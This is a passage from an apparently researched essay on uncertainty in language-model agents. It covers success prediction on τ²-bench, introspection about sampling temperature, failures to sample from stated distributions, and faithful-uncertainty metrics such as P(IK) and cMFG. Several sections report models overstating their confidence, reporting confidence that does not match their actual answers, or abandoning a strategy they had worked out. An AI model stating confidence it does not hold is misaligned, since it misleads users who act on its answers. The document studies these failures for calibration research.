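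The formula usefully separates the agent's draws from everyone else's. But the total measures uncertainty about which trajectory will occur, and people who deploy an agent mostly want to know whether it will do its job. Oh et al. want the measure to serve that purpose too, since they require successful trajectories to have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones.

They tested this on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers, using two older models. For each trajectory, they averaged two measures based on the agent's token probabilities: how improbable its text was and the entropy at each token. They also asked the agent how confident it was. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success or failure, where 0.5 is chance.

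| Model and tasks | Success rate | Improbability of text | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Token probabilities therefore predicted failure only weakly, with AUROCs between about 0.47 and 0.66. The highest figure is also based on very few failures, because Kimi-K2.5 completed nearly every telecom task.

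These scores cover the agent's actions but not the replies, which are the other half of the formula. Including the replies is hard because the agent doesn't know how likely a customer is to give each one. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the simulated customer's messages were, the results differed markedly from those based on the model that wrote the messages.

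Including the replies might not help in any case. An agent that asks "What day do you want to travel?" can't predict the answer, so the question adds entropy to the trajectory, but it also makes a correct booking much more likely. Oh and colleagues argue that a good measure would have to account for what the agent learns from such questions. When they simply averaged the uncertainty of the agent's actions, the result didn't separate successes from failures as the conversations went on. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more steeply toward the end of failed conversations than successful ones.

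### Two good routes to London

Another obstacle is that a spread over several actions may mean either that the agent doesn't know which one is right or that they are equally good. The same ambiguity arises with questions that have several good answers, and Oh and colleagues list it as an open problem for agents.

Suppose an agent has to get a passenger from Edinburgh to London and book a taxi to meet the train. One route ends at King's Cross and the other at Euston. Both take the same time and cost the same, and the agent picks each with probability one half. Its choice has an entropy of 1 bit, which does no harm if both trains run.

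Now suppose that one of the two trains is cancelled and the agent has no idea which. Its choice still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the passenger now has only a 50% chance of getting to London. Greedy decoding would make the agent pick King's Cross every time, which would remove the entropy but leave the passenger's chance at 50%.

| Situation | How the agent chooses | Entropy of its choices (bits) | Chance of success |
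|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains run | Train at random, taxi to match the ticket | 1 | 1 |
| One is cancelled | Train at random, taxi to match the ticket | 1 | 0.5 |
| One is cancelled | Always King's Cross, taxi to match | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both trains run | Train at random, then taxi's station at random | 2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent knows everything it needs to know about the trains. It fails half the time because it picks a station at random twice, once for the ticket and once for the taxi, like the agent that ordered a part for one pump and wrote the instructions for another. Either station would have been fine if the agent had kept to it. An agent that expects to forget its choice, or to choose again later without checking, should plan for that, for example by writing the station down or always using the same one.

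The entropy of a plan doesn't distinguish these cases. Determining whether variation in the path matters requires looking at the outcomes of the different paths.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, built a score that does this. They had five models attempt tasks from four sets, three of them from τ²-bench, once at temperature 0 and three more times at temperature 0.7. A separate model then read each repeat's trajectory alongside the first and judged whether both had reached the same outcome. An agent that booked King's Cross on one run and Euston on the next would count as consistent if the judge considered the results equivalent. Bouchard and Chauhan compared this score with others based on token probabilities, on whether the repeats used the same kinds of action, and on the model's assessment of its own trajectory.

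Token probabilities were again unreliable. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated 240 AUROCs from them, and 91 were below 0.5, which means that higher confidence tended to go with failure. The results depended a lot on how they combined scores from different turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one such score had an AUROC of about 0.73 when they averaged it over all turns and 0.23 when they used only the first turn.

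The score for equivalent outcomes was 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but only 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another. Like semantic entropy, the score does not detect errors that the agent repeats.

Comparing actions worked about as well as comparing outcomes. The best action score for each model and set of tasks had an average AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.686 for the outcome score. This comparison favors actions, because there were four action scores to choose from and only one outcome score. Still, it suggests that an agent that varies its actions on these tasks is often struggling, perhaps because few of the tasks offer a free choice like the one between the two stations. Most of the differences between scores are also too small to be sure of, since the airline set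 has only 50 tasks.

The repeated runs don't isolate the agent's own randomness either. Bouchard and Chauhan ran the simulated customer at temperature 0, but its answers still change when the agent asks different questions, so the scores reflect variation in the whole conversation. When they kept the conversation fixed on the airline tasks and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action, the best AUROC was 0.588. Much of the useful signal seems to come from how small differences develop over later turns.

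### Confidence that the task will succeed

Several researchers now estimate the probability of success directly, without measuring uncertainty about the agent's path. For coding agents, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that the task has succeeded given the whole trajectory, and estimates it from the model's internal activations. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks the claim that an agent did its job into smaller claims, estimates how well the record of a single run supports each, and combines the results. Under both definitions, an agent's confidence is not reduced just because it could have taken another good route.

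An agent partway through a task doesn't know its later draws, so it must average over them to estimate this probability. The cliff walker succeeds if it reaches the far end of the edge without falling. With ten squares to go, its chance of success is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. After five safe steps it is about 88%, and past the last square it is 100%. Each safe step makes success more likely, so the agent's own draws are evidence about whether the plan will succeed, but the agent learns nothing new from them about where the cliff is.

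This calculation works because the random moves are independent. A language-model agent's mistakes usually aren't independent, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good calibration at each step therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration for the trajectory. For example, suppose an agent must get ten steps right, and its 90% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. If the errors are independent, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If all ten steps depend on whether it understood the request, so that they are either all right or all wrong, it completes the task 90% of the time.

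Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors on different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. The agents also became overconfident late in a task, but averaging over all stages hid this.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to make this kind of prediction. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, chose an action and stated its confidence c that the attempt would eventually succeed. Hathidara chose eventual success as the target because several actions may be right at any step, which makes it unclear what a "correct" step would be. The confidence earned a reward of

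1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Like log loss, this rule on average favors an agent that states the true probability.

Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Part of this gain reflected how far the attempt had progressed. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained agent's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

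Hathidara then separated an agent's ability to tell which tasks are hard for it from its ability to tell which of several attempts at one task is going well. An overall score combines the two. Every attempt at a task begins with the same observation, so unless the environment is random, attempts end differently only because the agent sampled different actions. The second ability therefore amounts to noticing whether the sampled actions have been lucky so far. When the agent trained on live attempts, it learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one was harder.

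Even a correct probability of success isn't enough for an agent to decide what to do next. Lin and colleagues argue that it also needs to know whether a different action now would change the outcome. For example, the cliff walker halfway along the edge has an 88% chance of getting across. Moving up one row would lose it 2 points in extra steps but reduce its expected loss from falls by about 9 points.

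## Can a language model tell how random its own answers are?

An agent that plans around its own future randomness has to know how random it will be. That was easy for the cliff walker, because its programmer chose the share of random moves. A language model's randomness depends on the probabilities the network computes and the temperature the software applies to them. A model could have information about either, both or neither, but that information would be about its next output, not about the world.

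### Why the network can't see the temperature

At each step, the software applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores. The network's computation at that step is the same whether the temperature is 0.5 or 1.5, so a model that has not yet written anything has no evidence about its temperature setting.

Once a text has been generated, anyone who has it and the network's scores can estimate the sampling temperature. Suppose a text contains 100 places where the network gave one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The likelier token should turn up about 84 times at temperature 0.5 and about 60 times at temperature 2. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) works backward from the text by finding the temperature at which the scores of the chosen tokens add up to the expected total. With 200-token texts from small and medium-sized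 open models, the estimates were usually close to the true setting. They were worse at the extremes. Very low temperatures all produce nearly the same text, so a reader can't tell from the text which one was used.

In principle, a model could do something similar as it writes, because the network can use its internal states from earlier tokens and might compare its predictions with the tokens that were sampled. But developers have no obvious reason to train it to do this. Without that ability, it has to judge by the style of its text, as any other reader would.

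### A sentence about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested whether Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, could report its own sampling temperature. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

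Comșa and Shanahan count these correct answers as a minimal case of introspection. They don't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. But they gave examples and did not measure accuracy.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature, at settings from 0 to 2, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

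A further test used only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. Models judged three kinds of sentence: one they had just written, one of their own shown in a new prompt, and one written by another model. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on other models' text. The earlier result largely explains the chance accuracy. There were equal numbers of low and high temperatures, so a model that called every crazy sentence "HIGH" would be right half the time.

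### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The elephant answers qualify because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer.

Song and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. The process must give the model more reliable information about its internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They compare the elephant test to taking a sleeping patient's temperature. If the patient wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, that isn't introspection, because anyone in the room could have read it.

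Some of the newest models accept only a temperature of 1. Such a model might report its temperature correctly because its training data included the documentation. Neither definition would count this report, because it would not depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

The stricter definition seems more useful for deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because the model's own report adds nothing if an outsider can do equally well with the same text. The looser definition is enough for someone who just wants a correct answer, but the models in Song and colleagues' tests didn't meet it either, since their reports were no more accurate than guesses.

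*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, lists the temperature result as evidence against "privileged access", the idea that a model can reach information about itself that outsiders can't reliably get from its behavior. But temperature is an odd test of privileged access, because the setting is outside the network. A fairer test would be to ask the model about something the network computes.

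### Knowing one's own distribution of answers

The network computes the probability of each possible next token. If an agent is about to answer A or B with a single token and gives A a probability of 0.7, that number exists inside the network just before the draw, though the model may not be able to put it into words. To work out how often it will say A, the model would also need to know the temperature, since at a temperature of 0.5 it would say A 84% of the time.

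Longer answers make it harder for a model to tell how random its answer is. The probability that it will answer A after a page of reasoning is a sum over every page it might write, and the network never computes that sum. To estimate it, the model would have to predict its own behavior from general knowledge or answer the question many times.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a task that separates a model's ability to predict its own answers from its knowledge of the subject, which are easy to confuse. The experimenter shows the model a question and the correct answer, asks how likely it would have been to give that answer, and compares the estimate with fresh samples. In one example, the question describes two men in a clothing shop and asks which of them was not interested in fashion. The text makes the answer clear, but the model replied "Not enough information"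 five times out of five. A model that predicted its own answers accurately would estimate its chance of being right as close to zero, even while looking at the right answer.

### Do models predict themselves better than others can?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same information about it. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, though Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

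*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats this kind of comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained on facts about how it answers questions and how its answers change, and also on the same kind of facts about the other model. Both learned to predict the answers much better, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did.

Other results also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behavior more than a different model's explanations did, even when the different model was stronger. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six developers, concludes that what models say about themselves is generic, and finds no tendency for more capable models to describe themselves better.

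Even a real advantage has several possible explanations. A model asked whether it would pick an odd or an even number might work out which number it would pick and then check whether that number is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with this kind of simulation. It would be privileged access, but the model would be doing the task, not observing itself doing it. Simulation also gives the model one answer at a time. A model that imagined picking 7 would learn that 7 was a likely pick, but not whether it would pick 7 on 60% of runs or 97%.

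Another explanation is similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models predict other models better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it could have an advantage in predicting its own answers without any introspection.

Experiments that try to rule out such explanations have mostly found little. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn. The models had to raise the score, which depended on internal activity that an observer couldn't see in the text. Four open models showed only small and inconsistent effects. This tested control, though, and a model might be able to read a state that it can't change.

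Most of this research is about which answer a model will give, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can tell how much its answers vary.

### Asking a model to flip a coin

In a coin-flip test, the model has to bring its probabilities to a requested value rather than describe them. To answer A 70% of the time at temperature 1, the network only has to give A a probability of 0.7, because sampling will then pick A at that rate.

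In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o this instruction in 200 separate calls at temperature 1, and it returned A every time. When asked for a coin flip, it returned heads 85% of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it mostly returned 37.

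Yet GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 distribution accurately in a single reply, though that isn't very impressive, since the numbers were in the prompt. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. The error was 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the distribution of answers directly, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one at a time.

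So the model can describe the target well without describing its own behavior. If GPT-4o reported that it would answer A 70% of the time, that figure would match its instructions but not how often it actually answers A.

When a model's answers don't match the odds it was given, the error is in its probabilities before the random draw. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it for a flip. Before anything was drawn, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. No temperature can correct this, because raising it only moves the two probabilities closer to 50/50, and lowering it makes heads even likelier. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, changing the temperature could work in theory but not in practice. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the scores of the two tokens.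 The gap was 14, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2 for GPT-4o.

Post-training seems to make the problem worse. OLMo-2's developers released a version from each stage of training, and its average error on five targets rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% when it had to choose evenly among ten, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. This fits the tendency of reward training to concentrate probability on one answer, although Jang and colleagues found the same effect in a model whose developers describe no reinforcement learning.

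The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model's answers match a target probability. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B for a 0 or a 1 at each of 101 target probabilities. Its frequencies were off by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 points when it also gave the probability of a 0.

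Arabi and colleagues reduced the error by training the model. Their method samples a group of answers, then rewards each answer if it was rarer among the others than its target frequency and penalizes it if it was more common. If the target for heads is 30% but 60% of the other answers were heads, another "heads" gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.6. For the coin above, training lowered the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times the target.

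### Newer models, with and without random numbers

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the other letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Haiku never did. When the probabilities were equal, Gemini 3.8 Flash's choices varied with the order of the options. It chose the letter named first in the instruction 35% of the time when that letter was listed first among the options and 67% of the time when it was listed second, which averaged to a nearly perfect 51%.

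Foster also let the models call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the requested and actual frequencies.

| Model | Without random numbers | With random numbers | Expected from perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
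| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A model that always picked the likelier letter, and got only the 50% case right, would be off by 15.4 points on average. Without the tool, every model did slightly worse than that.

With the tool, the model can read the random number. If it chooses to answer A whenever the number is below 0.7, it can calculate from that threshold that it will answer A 70% of the time, without any insight into its own network.

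Showing the models their earlier choices was a poor substitute. Over ten choices at 50%, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split that a fair coin would produce only about a quarter of the time. Five of the six models switched letters on at least 80% of turns, so anyone who knew the last choice could usually predict the next. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a more favorable finding, that some models' samples fitted the target more closely than truly random samples did. The same habit may explain this, since a sampler that fits too well is probably keeping count of its earlier choices.

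A model that overestimates how random its choices are can also misjudge how well its plans will work. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request, chosen at random with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time, whichever server it attacked. The models' actual choices were so uneven that an attacker who had studied those choices would succeed between 97% and 99.9% of the time.

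Models don't always use a source of random numbers when they have one. Foster's models also played a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, in which the best strategy is to choose between the two options at random, with the right probabilities. Without the tool, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out those probabilities in every reply that Foster sampled for close reading, but then argued for one option anyway. With the tool, Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of the games with higher prizes. Even with access to random numbers, four of the six models were predictable enough for an informed opponent to win between 4% and 14% more than it could against a player who randomized correctly.

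## What should an honest statement of confidence measure?

Suppose the agent that is 70% sure of A has just answered A, and a user asks how sure it is. The user may be asking how likely A is to be true, how often the agent gets such questions right, or how likely it is to say A again. At most temperatures these questions have different answers, so a reply of "70%" may not answer the one the user meant.

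### Three numbers for one agent

As before, we assume that the agent's sampling probabilities at temperature 1 equal its credences. We also assume that its credences are calibrated, so the answer it favors is right on 70 out of 100 questions like this one.

| Setting | Credence in A | Chance that a fresh answer is right | Chance that a fresh answer is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
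| T = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| T = 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Only the credence is the same at every temperature. At T = 2, the chance that a newly sampled answer is right is 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.54.

A user who has received the answer A and must decide whether to act on it needs the agent's credence in A. A company considering the agent for such questions needs to know how often the agent will be right. An engineer who will call the agent twice, once for a pump part and once for the fitting instructions, needs to know whether both responses will be based on the same answer.

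A bare "I'm 70% sure" could mean any of these, because each of the numbers is 0.70 at some common setting.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) names two of these quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a given answer being correct. The researchers showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". The agent in the example should have a P(True) of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B at any sampling temperature.

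P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. To train models to predict it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was two-thirds.

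P(IK) includes sampling randomness by definition. For the example agent, the share of right samples will be 0.70 if A is true and 0.30 if B is true. The agent doesn't know which is true, so its best estimate of that share is 0.58. If its operator switched to greedy decoding, the agent would be right 70% of the time and its estimate would be too low.

The "I know" in P(IK) can also mislead. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. Since 74 of the 100 numbers are composite, a model that picked at random would have a P(IK) of 0.74 without knowing what "composite" means. The 0.74 is a correct forecast of whether the model's next answer will be right, but it doesn't measure knowledge.

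The largest model in these experiments learned to predict P(IK) well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.864. After training only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on story completion, where its estimates were far too low. Adding a relevant document to the prompt raised P(IK), as it should, because the document gave the model new information.

P(True) became more accurate on short-answer questions when the prompt also contained other answers the model had sampled. The samples can help because a real model, unlike an ideal agent, may not account for the alternatives until the prompt lists them.

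### Faithful uncertainty

Other researchers want a model's words to match the chance that it would repeat itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define this kind of match, which later papers call faithful uncertainty or faithful calibration. To measure it, they

1. take a model's response and have a second model list the claims in it,
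2. score each claim's "decisiveness", the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging only by how the response words it,
3. sample 20 more answers to the same question and compute the model's confidence in the claim, which is 1 minus the share of those answers that contradict it, and
4. compare the two.

For a response with n claims, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

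At temperature 1, about 30% of the example agent's fresh answers would contradict A, so its confidence in A is 0.7. "I'm 70% sure it's A" would score 1, and a flat "It's A" would score 0.7.

Because this measure tests for contradiction, it penalizes fewer differences between answers than semantic entropy does. If a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, semantic entropy counts two different answers, but neither contradicts the other, so the model's confidence is 1. Under the judging model's instructions, a refusal also contradicts nothing, so a model that named a birthplace once and declined to answer the other 20 times would get full confidence in its one answer.

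Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the fullest case that a model's stated confidence should measure whether it would give the same answer again. A model can in principle learn to report this correctly because it depends only on the model, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the world, and the model may have no way to tell.

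They also argue that faithfulness is informative about individual answers. A model that said "60% sure" about every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its users couldn't tell which answers to doubt. This is a fair complaint about making calibration the only goal, but not about reporting credences, because a user who sees credences of 0.95 on one question and 0.55 on another can also tell which answer to check.

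Their third argument is that a model that stays silent when unsure withholds many correct answers. Published confidence scores mostly separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. A model that hedges can give those answers as guesses instead. This is a strong argument for expressing uncertainty, but it applies equally whether the hedge reports the model's credence or the chance that it would give the same answer again.

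Reporting consistency is also harder than it sounds, because the network can't see its temperature setting.

### How to read the scores

A model that is nearly always consistent could get a high average score just by sounding certain. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten confidence bands, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and weight the bands equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG.

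Yona, Geva and Matias tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to express uncertainty, the best score was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on one set. They give 0.5 to 0.7 as typical of current models.

These papers and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, because its decisiveness is 1 and the bands average 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 on average. But a model that added "it's 50/50" to every answer would be off by only 0.25 on average and score 0.75. One that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67.

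A score of 0.7 can therefore mean that a model has started to hedge, but not in the right places. This fits Yona and colleagues' plots, in which decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence, even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

The scores also depend on what counts as the model's internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated it in three ways for models that reason at length. One estimate used the network's hidden states and token probabilities, one used token probabilities alone, and one resampled each reasoning step ten times. On the same texts from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a modified version of cMFG averaged 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66, respectively.

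The methods also gave different confidence levels. QwQ-32B answered only 11% of a set of very hard expert questions correctly, and its average confidence on them was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method. These are averages over reasoning steps, so they needn't match the accuracy of the final answers. The estimate from token probabilities alone has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1 to get a number between 0 and 1. A different divisor would have made the same model look more or less honest.

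So "the model's internal state" is not yet a single quantity that a statement of confidence can match. Resampling at least measures something users can observe, but it has its own problem.

### Changing the temperature

Under greedy decoding, the example agent's confidence by the resampling formula is 1, so a faithful statement would be "I'm certain it's A". At T = 2, a faithful statement by the same formula would be "I'm 60% sure it's A". A is wrong 30% of the time in both cases.

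Real models show the same effect. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked a small model trained to forecast news events 296 questions, ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of its replies that agreed with its most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. But up to a temperature of about 1.6, its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%.

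The stated confidence of 50% was about 13 points higher than the model's accuracy throughout that temperature range. It was also 16 points lower than the model's rate of repeating its answer at a temperature of 0.2, and this gap narrowed at higher temperatures only because the replies became less consistent. A developer could therefore improve this model's faithfulness by raising the temperature, without changing its stated confidence.

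In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), nine small models answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly. The share of questions labeled "SURE" averaged 69% at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studied models that grade other models' answers, reports that calibration was worst at temperature 0 and best near 0.7 for most models.

A definition of faithful uncertainty therefore has to specify a sampling temperature, but the main papers don't. Yona and colleagues generate the answer with greedy decoding but don't give the temperature for their 20 resamples. Yona, Geva and Matias refer only to "repeated sampling".

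Combining a greedy answer with confidence from samples avoids the absurd result that every greedy answer is certain. But Yona, Geva and Matias say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A greedy model that says "I'm only 55% sure" would still give the user the same answer again. The 55% would describe how the model answers when sampled, which the user never sees.

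### Are repeated errors "honest mistakes"?

An error that appears in every sample, like the ones Tan and colleagues collected, also gets a confidence of 1. By this standard, a model that has learned a false birth year for a chemist should state it without hedging.

Defenders of faithful uncertainty accept this. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Yona and colleagues go further, arguing that calibration could make a model less truthful about itself. They imagine a model that learned from conspiracy websites and firmly believes a false claim. If its developer trained it to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure" because such claims are usually wrong, the model would misreport its own state.

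The reply is convincing when the model really has a credence near 1, because a person who sincerely believes a false date isn't lying when they state it. But a user might still prefer the hedge, since it would be a better guide to the truth. A model that had learned how often its firm beliefs are wrong would also have good reason to hold them less firmly.

The reply doesn't cover the agent that is 70% sure of A and runs under greedy decoding. It repeats A as reliably as the model with the false birth year repeats its answer, but its network gives B a probability of 0.3. An agent can be consistent because of a firm belief or because of its temperature setting, so consistency alone doesn't show that it is certain. If this agent said "I'm certain" and turned out to be wrong, that wouldn't be an honest mistake, because it was never certain.

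A defender of counting sampling randomness as uncertainty could fix the temperature at 1. That is a principled choice for base models, which tend to be well calibrated at that temperature, but post-training often changes their calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on human preferences looked badly overconfident at temperature 1, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

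Suppose reward training had raised the example agent's probability of A to 0.89. At T = 1 it would look 89% sure, and at T = 2.5 it would again say A 70% of the time. But we can only tell that 2.5 is the right temperature by checking the model's answers against the facts. Faithful uncertainty was attractive because it didn't require any facts about the world, but this correction does. Yona, Geva and Matias themselves list base models' loss of uncertainty during post-training as an open problem.

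### Prompting and training for faithful words

The simplest way to make a model hedge is to ask it to. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. To write better instructions, the paper's method, also called MetaFaith, has a strong model write a system prompt that describes the model under test as very good at judging its own certainty. The most effective version adds examples of hedging phrases.

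On one set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 when simply asked to express uncertainty and 0.75 with a MetaFaith prompt. The hedging examples alone raised the score to 0.69, so they account for about two-thirds of the gain. A model would also score 0.75 by calling every answer 50/50. The stronger evidence is that human annotators preferred MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

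Liu and colleagues also measured confidence in an odd way. They set the temperature to 1 but used beam search to get the responses for comparison, and beam search looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing them at random. If A and B were the only possible answers and each was a single token, an ordinary beam search would list each once. The agent's confidence in A would then be 50%, whether its credence was 0.7 or 0.99. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the temperature needs more study.

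In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to express its uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, using the model's unaltered probabilities, and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then added a phrase to each answer to match the resulting confidence, from "impossible" for 0.1 or below to "certain" for above 0.9, and trained the model on the results, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

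For OLMo2 13B, an open model, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 and was nearly as high on two question sets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The method of picking the answer made little difference to cMFG, which was 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 with plain sampling and 0.80 with sampling from only the more likely tokens.

Some of the resulting sentences are strange. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model usually named Woody Allen and called this "very likely" or "certain". But one sample read "It is almost impossible that the director of Anything Else is Hartman Genus." The model had sampled a name to which it gave a low probability, and its stated confidence correctly reflected that. On the test questions, the model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its greedy answers.

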